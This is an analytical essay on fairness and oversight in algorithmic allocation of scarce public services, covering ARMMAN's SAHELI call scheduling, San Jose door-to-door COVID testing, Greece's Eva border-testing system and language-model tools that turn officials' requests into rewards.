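Three common ways to allocate a scarce resource are to give it to the person who is worst off, give it to the person who would benefit most, or give everyone the same chance of getting it. These often conflict. Suppose a health worker at ARMMAN has time to call one of two women. A call would raise A's chance of listening next week from 5% to 10%, and B's from 50% to 70%.

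A system that maximises listening will call B, because a call raises her chance of listening by 20 percentage points and A's by only 5. Choosing by need would mean calling A, who is much less likely to hear the messages. Tossing a coin would give both women the same chance of a call and add 12.5 points on average. Over 1,000 calls, about 200 more women would listen if they were all like B, but only about 50 more if they were all like A.

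Even "benefit" and "need" can be defined in different ways. The call would double A's chance but raise B's by only two-fifths, so a score based on ratios, like the one in CHAHAK, would favour A. A is needier only if need means missing the messages. B might have a riskier pregnancy, which the phone log wouldn't record.

### Who received SAHELI's calls?

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less education and lower incomes, but the reward counted only listening. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared the women who were called with all those enrolled. Women with little or no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled but 5.5% of those called. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. The paper concluded that the calls had gone to the women ARMMAN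 wanted to favour.

That conclusion is a fair description, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm. The women chosen were compared with everyone enrolled, and the algorithm may have chosen mainly women who had stopped listening, as it did in the first field trial. If poorer women stop listening more often, picking at random from that group would also have favoured them. The reward also included nothing to preserve the pattern if a later model had estimated that better-educated women responded more.

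ARMMAN also records each woman's language, but the comparison doesn't cover it. The charity deliberately doesn't collect caste or religion. This protects privacy and keeps both out of the model, but nobody can then check whether some castes or religious groups got fewer calls.

The evidence on who gained is better. In *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, Verma, Singh and colleagues return to the comparison of 5,000 women eligible for calls with 5,000 who got none, dividing each group into quarters by how much the women had listened in the month before. Over three months, the calls added 39 seconds of listening per woman in the lowest quarter, compared with an average of 12 seconds across all quarters. The lowest quarter therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. These women had the most room to improve, so maximising listening mostly helped those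 who had listened least.

SAHELI did not help those who were furthest behind. It excluded anyone who had not listened to a single message in the past six weeks, because ARMMAN had found that some of these women had given a wrong number, had a phone that no longer worked or were not pregnant. The rule avoided wasted calls, but it may also have excluded women who could never answer at the time the messages came. A health worker can fix that problem by changing the time slot. In the follow-up survey of 134 people who remembered a call, 11 said they listened more because the health worker had done this. A woman could also request a call by ringing and hanging up, which cost her nothing, but someone who had never heard a message may not have known that.

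### Why some people never reach the top of the list

At the 2022 pace of calls and enrolments, SAHELI could reach at most about 22% of women with even one call. A lottery would have given every woman that same 22% chance, whereas a ranking guarantees some women a call and gives others no chance.

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, explain how the Whittle index can leave people out. The index gives priority to the people an intervention is most likely to move into a good state and keep there. Someone who would benefit slightly less than others can therefore miss out every time. In a simulation in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), almost half of the people never received an intervention under the index.

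Neglect can also reinforce itself. A person who gets no help may slip into a state where help achieves little, and the index then ranks them even lower. A few months earlier, A might have responded to a call as well as B does now.

ARMMAN sets a minimum gap between calls to the same woman. A woman who has just had a call leaves the list for several weeks and others move up, so the gap also partly prevents calls from going repeatedly to the same women.

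### What would a fairer rule cost?

Researchers have proposed several corrections, but they have tested them only in simulations or on past data.

#### A guaranteed minimum chance

Herlihy and colleagues keep the aim of maximising the total but give everyone some chance of help in every period:

maximise Σ f(p), with ℓ ≤ p ≤ u and Σ p ≤ k

Here p is a person's chance of getting help in each period, and f(p) is the long-run share of time they would spend in the good state. The minimum chance is ℓ, the maximum is u, and k is the number of people staff can help at once. For example, if a woman has a 30% chance of listening the week after a week she missed, and an 80% chance the week after one she listened, she will listen in 60% of weeks without any calls. If a call raises her chance of starting again from 30% to 45%, a 10% chance of a call each week raises her long-run share to about 61%.

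Herlihy and colleagues simulated 100 patients over 180 periods, in each of which staff could help 20 patients. The table shows each rule's improvement over no help as a share of the Whittle index's improvement.

| Rule | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Whittle index with no minimum | 100% |
| Minimum chance of 5.6% per period | 88.7% |
| Minimum chance of 10% per period | 80.8% |
| Fixed rotation | 57.0% |
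| Random choice | 50.0% |

The 10% minimum chance commits half of all the help in advance, since the average chance is 20%, yet it loses only about a fifth of the improvement. Some of that loss is unrelated to fairness, because the method sets each person's chance once and ignores how they are doing now, which led to a 2.6% loss even with no minimum.

A simpler rule did slightly better. It followed the index but reserved some places, at random times, for people who had not yet had a turn. It kept 90.8% when each person had to get at least one turn every 18 periods, and 81.5% when they had to get one every ten. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) analyses a rule that follows the index until the last few slots, then uses those for anyone still waiting. When Herlihy and colleagues tried a similar rule, it kept 87.4% and 78.0% respectively.

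Such a guarantee would be small with resources as scarce as ARMMAN's. In the simulation, the 5.6% minimum used 28% of the help. The same share of SAHELI's calls would have given each woman about a 6% chance of receiving one call during her whole time in the programme.

The closest thing to a field test is the job-search trial in Jordan, which gave every participant at least a 5% chance of each kind of help. This minimum was meant for measuring the effects, not for fairness.

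#### Putting the worst-off group first

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, look at results instead of chances. One of their rules is:

maximise the lowest average result of any group

The algorithm hands out the budget one unit at a time, always to the group whose average is lowest. The weakness is that a group that hardly responds can receive the whole budget. If one group were all like A and another all like B, every call would go to the first group, because its members would still be at 10% after a call. Those calls would add only a quarter as much listening as calls to the second group.

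Their other rule, called maximum Nash welfare, multiplies the groups' results together:

maximise (result of group 1) × (result of group 2) × …

Calling A gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050, and calling B gives 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so this rule also chooses A. But if a call raised A's chance only to 6%, the product for calling A would be 0.030 and this rule would switch to B, while the first rule would still choose A. Multiplying therefore favours people who are behind only if helping them raises their chances enough.

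In a simulated maternal health programme, these rules reduced the total by at most 15% and made the groups' results two to four times more equal. In a simulated diabetes programme, they reduced the total by almost nothing when the reward gave at least half its weight to blood sugar. However, the maternal simulation had 60 calls a week for 200 women, far more per woman than in SAHELI. Killian and colleagues did not test the rules in the field.

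#### Equal treatment of groups

A third approach maximises the total while giving each group the same amount per person. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can backfire. It models a hypothetical programme of free rides to court, using 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. People who miss a court date risk arrest and jail. With a budget of $50,000 a year, maximising attendance would mean spending $6.86 per White client but only $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

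Equal spending would close that gap but pay for fewer rides. Suppose a return trip costs $50 for people who live nearer and $100 for people who live farther away, and each ride raises a person's chance of attending by 25 percentage points. Spending $10,000 on the nearer group would buy 200 rides, and 50 more people would attend. Splitting the money equally would buy 150 rides, and about 38 more would attend. The nearer group would still get twice as many rides. Giving both groups the same number of rides would reduce the gain to about 33. Someone therefore has to decide whether to equalise spending, rides or something else before an algorithm can do it.

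Researchers who worked on SAHELI have tried more flexible versions on past data. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate budget for each group while training the prediction model, and reports "little sacrifice in utility". *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Singh, Tambe and Taneja) adds a penalty that grows as the people selected differ more from the whole population, and reports early results suggesting that fairness could improve without making the solution worse. But this penalty would conflict with ARMMAN's goals, because it would penalise extra calls to women with little education.

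*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) also points out that equality between groups does not guarantee fairness within them. The algorithm in *Bi‐Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) sets a budget for each group and then picks the most responsive people in it. If A and B were both poor and belonged to the same group, it would still choose B.

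### An algorithm and local health workers in San Jose

The door-to-door COVID-19 testing trial, also in Santa Clara County, compared the algorithm with alternatives that included relying on people who knew the area. Latinx people made up 60% of residents in East San Jose, but only 49% of the people tested at a nearby church and 31% at the county fairgrounds. Community health workers, known as *promotores*, offered tests at people's homes to try to close that gap.

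Chugg and colleagues divided the area into segments of about 100 households. On two days a week, they randomly assigned each team to one of two rules. The bandit-style rule used the past week's results and favoured places where few people had been tested. The case-count rule used confirmed cases per person on the previous day. On two other days, the health workers chose where to go, because they had asked to use their own knowledge, such as where a social gathering was taking place.

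| Who or what chose the area | Tests | Positive (95% interval) | Visits that led to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit-style rule | 195 | 10.8% (6.8 to 16.0) | 23.4% |
| Case-count rule | 153 | 2.6% (0.7 to 6.6) | 10.7% |
| Health workers | 361 | 6.4% (4.1 to 9.4) | 50.5% |

The bandit-style rule found 21 infections in 195 tests, while the health workers found 23 in 361, a difference with a p-value of about 0.07. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because the health workers chose on different days. If each successful visit led to one test, the health workers found about 3.2 infections per 100 visits, compared with 2.5 under the bandit-style rule. The rule clearly did better than the case-count formula, but part of that advantage may come from using a week of data instead of a day.

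The researchers also checked whether the visits led to more testing or only replaced tests that people would have had elsewhere. Each rule picked twice as many segments as the teams could visit, and a random half were left unvisited as controls. Residents had 217 tests in the segments visited under the bandit-style rule and 114 in its control segments. Under the case-count rule, the figures were 373 and 233. The places that health workers chose had no such control.

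Among the people tested at home, 87.6% were Latinx and 12.7% were 65 or older, both higher than at the fixed sites. This was probably due mostly to the health workers, because they made the visits under all three methods. But Asian residents made up 8.6% of those tested at home, compared with 33% at the church and 39% at the fairgrounds. This matters less if they were already getting tests at those sites, but it would have been a problem if the county had replaced the sites with home visits.

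Chugg and colleagues could not tell whether the programme reduced infections, and they caution that it might not work in places without such a trusted network, where they suggest using the algorithm. Where such a network exists, health workers could choose the streets and times within areas that the algorithm ranks highly, but the trial did not test that combination.

### Who pays for exploration?

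In a drug trial, exploration disadvantages the patients who get the treatment that looks worse. When a system allocates tests or phone calls, the person chosen for exploration gets something useful, and whoever would otherwise have received the test or call loses out. The person who loses out can't consent, because they usually never learn that they missed anything.

Exploration can also help people a service has neglected. In San Jose, the bonus for uncertainty sent tests to neighbourhoods where infection counts might have been low only because few people had been tested. SAHELI's early version did not explore, so it did not call women in groups with low estimates to check whether those estimates were right.

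Control groups bear a similar cost, and the safeguards varied:

- **SAHELI:** Women had agreed to join mMitra, and ethics boards at ARMMAN and Google approved the studies. Women in the group without calls still got the recorded messages and could request a call. Verma and colleagues don't describe separate consent to being in that group, or any compensation.
- **San Jose:** Residents could refuse a test. The county and Stanford classed the work as public health surveillance, which US rules exempt from review by an ethics board. The health workers were paid and got healthcare subsidies, but Chugg and colleagues mention no payment to residents.
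- **Jordan:** Everyone in the job-search trial, including the control group, got a small payment.

Taxpayers picked for the IRS's random research audits have less choice than any of these people, because they can't decline.

### Is a larger total worth it?

Every call that goes to A for the sake of fairness is one that B doesn't get, and B is probably poor too, like most women in mMitra. Suppose half of the women are like A, half are like B, and there are enough calls for half of them. A woman who didn't know which type she was would have a 37.5% chance of listening if the calls went to women like B, but only 30% if they went to women like A, so she would have good reason to choose the rule that maximises the total. The case for that rule is stronger when the stakes are high, as with rides to court, where a more equal rule could mean that more people go to jail.

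But real women differ in predictable ways, and B's gain doesn't help A. If A responds less because she shares a phone or has had less help in the past, the rule adds to a disadvantage she already has. Killian and colleagues give the example of patients with diabetes who are good with technology and respond quickly to a blood-sugar monitor. Maximising the total would give them priority over patients who need a monitor for about twice as long to become healthy, widening the gap between the two groups.

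The total also measures benefit only as accurately as the reward does. SAHELI counted an extra week of listening equally for A and B, though it might do more for A's health. The estimate of how A would respond to a call is likely to be poor as well if women like her seldom get calls.

These are good reasons to give everyone a minimum chance of receiving a scarce resource, but not to put the worst off first in every case, which could waste most of it. In the simulation by Herlihy and colleagues, a modest minimum reduced the improvement by about a tenth. In a real programme, it would also provide data on people whom the system would otherwise ignore. A minimum might even protect the total, because Herlihy and colleagues note that clinicians who find an algorithm unfair may abandon it for a simple rotation, which lost 43% of the improvement in their simulation.

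## How can officials state goals they will not put into numbers?

A fairer rule usually lowers the total benefit, so someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Officials often don't want to name a figure, especially one that puts a price on health. The designers of Greece's border-testing system faced this problem when planning its laboratory network.

### A menu of laboratory networks

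Many of Greece's ports of entry were on remote islands. Couriers collected samples twice a day, so each port could use only nearby laboratories, and all routes from ports to laboratories cost about the same to run. Some laboratories needed dry swabs and others wet ones, and using both kinds complicated a port's work. The plan had to last all summer because changing it midway would have been too expensive and risky.

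Bastani and colleagues gave the network this objective, in simplified form:

maximise (infections found) − β × (routes) − γ × (ports using both kinds of swab)

β is the number of infections that officials would accept missing to save one route. γ is the number they would accept missing to spare one port from handling both kinds of swab. Officials were "reluctant or unable" to set such weights, which compare public health with money. The designers therefore built a tool that solved the problem for many values of β and γ. It displayed each resulting network next to the number of infections it would probably find, and officials picked the plan they preferred.

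The published example covers 18 laboratories and 31 ports, with plans ranging from 31 routes (one per port) to 43. Using 43 routes would have raised shipping costs by almost 40% but found only slightly more infections. Limiting each port to one kind of swab would have missed no infections, so officials didn't need a value for γ. They also had reason to prefer few routes because a backlog was less likely to spread if each port used a single laboratory. This planning tool shaped a deployed system, but the tool itself made a one-off choice and did not learn.

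The menu worked well because the curve was nearly flat. If the curve had been steep, officials would have faced the same hard choice, but with better information.

Picking a plan also implies a weight, even if nobody states it. Suppose 31 routes would find 970 infections and 43 would find 1,000. Officials who choose the smaller network give up finding 30 infections to save 12 routes, so they value saving a route at least as much as finding 2.5 infections. They never have to say this publicly, which makes the decision easier for them to make but harder for anyone else to challenge.

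A menu made by varying weights can also leave out reasonable compromises. In the same example, a plan with 37 routes that finds 980 infections would never appear, because one of the other two plans scores higher at every value of β. The designers also choose which outcomes the menu compares. This one included total infections found, shipping and swabs, but not how evenly tests were distributed among the islands.

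### Choosing between outcomes

Officials can't compare alternative call lists for thousands of women every week, so a system like SAHELI needs a rule it can reuse. One way to get a rule is to ask people which of two outcomes they prefer and work out the weight that fits their answers.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who simulated free rides to court in California, wrote a formula that could use such a weight:

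utility = share of clients who attend − λ × Σ |group's spending per person − average spending per person|

Suppose plan A gets 900 of 1,000 clients to court, and the groups' spending gaps add up to $5. Plan B gets 890 clients to court with gaps of $2, and plan C gets 880 to court with no gaps. An official who chooses B over A gives up 0.01 in attendance rate to reduce the gaps by $3, so λ must be at least 0.01 / 3, or about 0.0033. If the official also chooses B over C, λ is at most 0.01 / 2, or 0.005. More comparisons would narrow the range.

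Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead chose their own weight. They set λ at 0.004, which makes a $1 reduction in the gaps worth four more appearances per 1,000 clients. In simulations with a budget of $5 per client, one of their bandits spent $2.21 less than average on each Vietnamese client at that weight, compared with $3.36 less when λ was zero.

They also surveyed 136 Americans about a hypothetical county where half the residents were Black and half were White, and Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Respondents saw a chart of ways to divide the rides and how many people would attend court under each. Most would accept fewer court appearances to give Black residents more rides. On average, Democrats and Republicans each gave Black residents about half the rides, but people within each party disagreed widely.

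That disagreement makes a single weight hard to justify. If half the public would set λ at zero and half at 0.01, the average of 0.005 would represent nobody's view. The 136 respondents also had no particular connection to the courts. The survey asked them about the share of rides, but the formula penalises differences in spending.

Answers can depend on how researchers ask the question. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed the options in ascending order to some people and descending order to others, because people may favour the first ones they see. This keeps one order from biasing the average, but it doesn't remove the order's influence on each person. An even split may also have appealed simply because it looked like a natural compromise. People might have chosen differently if the chart had shown dollars per person instead of rides.

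Some people refuse to state a trade-off that involves race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest a less direct method, which is to ask them to choose between pairs of realistic scenarios. Even a clear answer may be unusable, because the law often prevents US agencies from considering race when they allocate resources. The rides programme was hypothetical, and no agency has adopted the weight.

### Working backwards from an expert's choices

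Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would make an expert's recorded choices most likely. If a manager keeps phoning older mothers instead of younger ones who would respond equally well, the program infers that the manager values an older mother's listening more. But the manager may phone older mothers only because they tend to answer during office hours, in which case that inference would be wrong.

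Researchers tried a version of this with ARMMAN's data in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*. No manager could plan calls individually for thousands of women, so there was no expert record to learn from. Their method, WHIRL, creates one:

1. A manager looks at which groups got calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women. ARMMAN's risk score gives a woman one point each for little schooling, a low income and not owning a phone. Two or three points count as high risk.
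2. The program edits the ten-week record by moving calls at random from women in the first group to women in the second. It treats the edited record as the expert's choices.
3. It starts with a reward of zero for everyone, calculates the Whittle indexes, and adjusts each woman's reward to maximise Σ log P(edited choices | rewards).
4. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards. The manager then approves the change or gives a different instruction.

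The researchers tested WHIRL in simulation using records of 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. They compared it with a handwritten reward that assigned 1 when a high-risk woman listened, 0 when she didn't, and 0.3 for a low-risk woman either way. The handwritten reward left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call, compared with seven under WHIRL. Because the handwritten reward was the same for every high-risk woman who listened, the calls went to those who would respond most. WHIRL can give each woman her own reward, and its random edits spread the calls across the group.

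These rewards are hard to interpret as statements of value. Suppose a call raises one woman's chance of listening by 5 percentage points and another's by 20. To give them equal priority when planning one week ahead, WHIRL must set the reward for the first woman's listening four times as high. The manager only wanted both to have a fair chance of a call. If the first woman later becomes as responsive as the second, the same rewards will give her four times the second woman's priority, which nobody asked for.

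WHIRL can also produce the opposite of what the manager asked for. In one test, the instruction was to move calls to women who had missed the latest message and heard at most one of the last three. Women who had missed the latest but heard the two before it were supposed to lose calls, but they got more. The researchers considered this sensible because these women would join the target group if they missed another message. They may be right, but a manager could object only after noticing the change in the simulation results.

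The simulated effect on listening was usually small. For example, an instruction to favour women with less schooling and women without their own phone increased calls to the first group by 25% and their listening by 0.4%. Calls to the second group rose by 54% and their listening by 1%.

Using an edited record avoids copying a manager's habits, but it can preserve patterns from the earlier bandit algorithm that chose who got the original calls. WHIRL keeps any of those patterns that the instruction doesn't change. If the bandit had selected too few women who spoke a certain language, an instruction about income might not correct that.

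The researchers wrote that WHIRL needed more work before deployment, including tests with managers in other Indian states. Verma and colleagues still describe the original listening reward in their review of SAHELI's five years.

### Asking in plain language

Health workers might find it easier to write "prioritise older mothers" than to compare scenarios or edit formulas. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model, Google's Gemini Pro, to turn such requests into rewards for ARMMAN's calls.

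The language model receives the request and a list of what ARMMAN records about each woman, then writes two possible reward functions in code. The system trains an allocation policy on each one in a simulator and summarises how the listening is distributed across age, income and other groups. The language model picks the reward function whose results best match the request and uses it as an example for a second round.

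Behari and colleagues tried 16 requests in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. For each request, they wrote the reward they had in mind and scored the other rewards against it:

score = (result − result of random calls) / (result of intended reward − result of random calls)

The ordinary reward, which treats every mother's listening equally, averaged 0.57. The language model's rewards averaged 0.87 without a review of simulation results and 0.93 with one. The full method scored at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 requests.

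The language model was better at finding the relevant characteristic than at choosing its weight. For a request to favour older mothers, the model generated one reward that made the oldest group's listening worth only 1.2 times as much as anyone else's, while the intended reward made it worth 21 times as much. The request didn't include a number, so neither weight is obviously wrong. An official can use this method to avoid setting a weight, but the model then sets it, and the official may never see it. The score of 0.93 measures agreement with the researchers' interpretation, which might not be what a health worker meant.

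The model did worse on vague requests. Behari and colleagues took "technically challenged" to mean women who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. In one example, the model instead favoured women who used a husband's phone and had also joined through certain organisations. On average, only about 6% of the characteristics it used for this request were ones the researchers intended. The researchers tested requests only in English and did not use the method for real calls.

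#### When a request names two groups

A request to help two groups can help one at the other's expense. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested the Decision-Language Model on requests such as favouring both older and low-income mothers. The model sometimes picked a reward that greatly benefited one group and left the other worse off than under the ordinary reward. A request could also affect people it didn't mention. When the request was to prioritise low-income women, highly educated women listened less.

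Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, uses a language model to generate 20 candidate rewards but not to make the final choice. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request. The user then picks a rule for combining the scores. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
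| A | 30 | 2 | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 26 | 168 | 12 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 29 | 180 | 9 |

A has the highest sum, C the highest product, and B the highest minimum score. The user still has to make a value judgement, but can see what it involves.

The researchers simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. They used ARMMAN's records for how women listened without a call but invented most of the data on how the women would respond to one. In the table below, the first column adds up the changes in listening for the groups named in a request. The second measures how much listening shifted between groups that the request didn't mention.

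| Method | Change for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| With a request to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| With side effects included in the scores | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the first model to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit and barely reduced the side effects. Measuring side effects and including them in the choice worked much better, but the user has to think of each side effect first, and it must involve something that ARMMAN records, which rules out caste and religion.

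Later work tries to make the translation more reliable. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trains a language model to turn public-health priorities into rewards. *VORTEX* (2025) keeps the system's original objective and looks for compromises between that objective and an official's request. But *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) notes that turning each piece of expert advice into a numerical reward is still a bottleneck. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that such rewards can inherit biases and inconsistencies from the language used to describe a preference.

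*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) takes an approach similar to the Greek menu. It starts with 200 rewards that a language model generated for a health-call problem and looks for a small set of policies that would suit many ideas of fairness. This seems a more sensible use of language models, because they help generate the options and people choose. None of this work on language models is known to have been used to decide who got a real call.

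### Whose goal should it be?

All these methods need someone to answer the questions, give the instructions or pick from the menu. Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) that who gets to do this matters more than how well the algorithm works. Kasy is an Oxford economist who worked on the Jordan job-search trial and helped develop exploration sampling.

Kasy starts from the definition of AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, so somebody has to choose the reward. People want different things, so the choice creates winners and losers, and a society can judge it only by weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Kasy argues that, in practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy usually makes the choice. He concludes that most harm comes from algorithms that successfully pursue those people's goals, not from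 algorithms that fail to maximise their reward. His remedy is democratic control, which could operate within a workplace, within a country or internationally.

The Jordan trial is a mild example because its six-week measure largely reflected the goals of the aid organisation and its donors rather than those of the jobseekers.

In a favourable review of Kasy's work, Autor (2026) considers the objection that people can reject AI products they don't like. He accepts Kasy's answer that companies have taken control of data that everyone helped to create. The objection is even weaker for public services, because a taxpayer can't choose a different tax agency. Autor also notes that Kasy doesn't fully explain whether his argument is specific to AI or applies to corporate power in general, and that many readers will doubt whether today's democracies are capable of the job. Kasy's proposals go beyond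 elections and include selecting citizens at random to deliberate, as in a jury. For instance, a panel of mothers could choose among several ways to allocate ARMMAN's calls.

Kasy's diagnosis fits these public systems only partly. ARMMAN and the mothers both wanted healthier babies. SAHELI counted listening mainly because the charity could measure it every week, and a vote would not have made health quicker to measure. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), a policy brief by Kasy, links concentrated control to the huge data centres behind modern AI, but expensive computing wasn't the main source of control in these systems. Eva's software cost very little to run. The scarce resource was expertise, which came largely from universities and, in SAHELI's case, Google.

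Technical choices also matter more than Kasy suggests. Autor quotes him as arguing that different supervised learning algorithms give roughly the same predictions, so citizens can focus on the objective. But in SAHELI's second field trial, a different training method prevented about three times as many engagement drops with the same reward and number of calls. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026) also suggests that Kasy may understate technical problems such as explaining an algorithm's decisions.

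His argument is strongest for the tax audits, where the choice of which dollars to count affected the racial gap more than prediction quality did. But the IRS already answers to an elected government, so democratic control would need to give the people affected some way to influence that choice.

There is little recent evidence on what people consider fair in these programmes. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) cites older psychological research showing that people care about having a say as well as about the result. In one case, a judge dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, but she left court angry because he hadn't heard her evidence.

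Caiata and colleagues turn this idea into a rule, equal say, that gives each person an equal share of the decision. Suppose a testing van can visit one of two sites each day. Two neighbourhoods benefit only from site 1, and a third benefits just as much, but only from site 2. Maximising the total benefit would send the van to site 1 every day. Under equal say, each neighbourhood controls a third of the days, so the van goes to site 2 on one day in three. Caiata and colleagues prove that equal say can conflict with both maximising the total and making results equal, so someone still has to choose between these values.

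The rule is less helpful for deciding who gets a phone call. If every woman's first choice is to get the call herself, giving them equal say amounts to holding a lottery, regardless of how much a call would help each of them.

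## Who could check, change or stop these systems?

Giving people a say in the goal is of little use if nobody can later check the results or change course. The table compares who could do either in the main cases. It also includes a programme to replace lead water pipes in Flint, Michigan, where the use of an algorithm became part of a court case.

| Case and status | Who chose the reward | Who saw results as they came in | Who could override the algorithm | What an affected person could do |
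|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Greece (in operation) | The designers, with Greek officials | Officials and the designers | Officials, through test budgets and entry rules; border agents, who picked a few travellers themselves | Ask for their data to be deleted; no known way to contest a test |
| SAHELI, India (in operation) | ARMMAN's experts and the researchers | ARMMAN and the researchers | ARMMAN, for example by allowing one call per woman | Ask for a call |
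| Lead pipes, Flint (in operation) | University researchers and programme staff | The researchers and programme staff; from 2019, also the groups suing the city | The mayor and a contractor; later a federal court | Refuse a dig, or go to court |
| Job-search support, Jordan (field trial) | The researchers and the IRC | The research team | The research team | No known way to switch to another kind of help |
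| Adaptive clinical trials (field trials) | The trial team | Often an independent monitoring board | The trial team, often on the board's advice | Refuse or leave, but not choose a treatment |
| US tax audits (existing selection system; bandit tested only on past data) | IRS officials | IRS staff, with later reviews by federal watchdogs | IRS officials | Dispute the tax bill, but not the decision to audit |

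People could often refuse what an algorithm assigned them, but they could seldom ask for something it had given to others. ARMMAN was an exception, since any woman could request a call. A jobseeker in Jordan who would have preferred cash to a planning calendar could not ask for the cash instead.

No outside body is known to have followed the results of Eva or SAHELI as they came in, the way a monitoring board does in a clinical trial.

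### How Greek officials monitored Eva

Greek officials had a dashboard with two daily charts. One showed the estimated infection rate for each type of traveller, with its confidence interval. The other showed how many arriving travellers of each type Eva had and had not selected for testing. Together they let officials check that most tests were going to the riskiest types. The designers also met twice a week with a committee of scientists and policymakers, so officials could question a strange result within days.

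Officials had more control over the policies surrounding the algorithm than over its individual choices. The Secretary General of Public Health set the number of tests at each port, and the prime minister's office approved changes to the entry rules. But Bastani and colleagues describe the choice of whom to test as "entirely algorithmic". Eva made its selections at midnight, and the system had to send out all the QR codes within five minutes, so nobody could have reviewed tens of thousands of households first. Officials could notice a bad pattern and ask for a change, but they could not realistically correct that night's list.

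Officials needed to understand Eva's method well enough to trust it. Eva grouped travellers by country or region, so an epidemiologist could compare an estimate with other news from the same place. A more complicated model might have used the data better, but officials would have found it harder to tell a real outbreak from an error.

### What one extra case could do

Bastani and colleagues tested how a standard complex model would have behaved. They trained a gradient boosted machine, which combines many small decision trees, on 67,154 records from the two weeks before 1 September 2020. The model predicted infection from each traveller's country, age group and gender. They then added one invented traveller from country A who had tested positive, with age and gender chosen at random, and retrained the model.

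Among the other countries, country B's estimate fell by 81%, while country G's rose by 504%. This test relied on past data, and the complex model was never used to choose whom to test at the border.

Country B's estimate had been above 3%. An 81% fall from 3% would leave it at about 0.6%, just above the 0.5% at which officials usually began to discuss stricter entry rules. One positive test from an unrelated country could have turned an urgent case into a marginal one. A jump like country G's could have led officials to grey-list a country with few infections. Either change would have been hard to explain to the government concerned.

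The designers wanted a method in which adding one positive case never lowers any type's estimate, a property they call perturbation monotonicity. Raw percentages have this property, and Eva's method of pulling them towards the average nearly has it. Suppose there are 170 countries, and the 101st traveller tested from country A is the first to be positive. Country A's raw rate rises from 0 to about 1%, which raises the average across countries by about 0.006 percentage points. If the strength of the pull stays the same, the estimate for the small country in the earlier example rises from 0.46% to about 0.465%.

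In practice, the new case also slightly changes the strength of the pull, so Bastani and colleagues proved the property only in the limit of a very large number of types.

The test supports their choice, but it used a single invented case, and other cases might have moved the estimates less. Stable estimates can also be inaccurate, as they would be from a model that always estimated zero infections.

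### Privacy and outside scrutiny

Eva's designers worked with the Secretary General, data protection officers, lawyers and epidemiologists to keep intrusive questions off the travel form. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a report for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, noted that the form asked nothing about health and that the government promised to destroy personal data after 23 days. Bastani and colleagues add that travellers could ask for earlier deletion, and that Eva could access only grouped records or records without names.

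Removing names does not make people anonymous. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a woman in her thirties from Gozo, in Malta, who is the only such traveller to arrive on a given day. Anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out who she is and whether she tested positive.

Age and gender never defined a risk group, so Eva did not single people out for either. But this also meant the form collected two personal details that never affected who was tested. The designers couldn't have known this beforehand, because research at the time suggested both mattered. They could have reconsidered the questions after a few weeks, unless contact tracers needed the answers for something else.

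Travellers had little information about how the system worked. Chelioudakis found that the official website didn't make clear how a traveller's country affected the risk assessment. In December 2020, after Eva had stopped, the European Parliament research note *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread* (Kritikos) called for impact assessments of such systems and constant monitoring by health and data protection authorities. Nature's 2021 editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* listed independent verification of Eva's accuracy among the remaining challenges.

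No independent audit of Eva is publicly known. Four anonymous referees reviewed the designers' paper for *Nature*, but peer review does not check a running system. The designers published their code and some grouped data, so outsiders can examine the method. Reproducing the exact results requires detailed records that are available only with permission from the Greek Ministry of Civil Protection. The ministry has a good privacy reason to restrict them, but it was also one of the bodies that used Eva.

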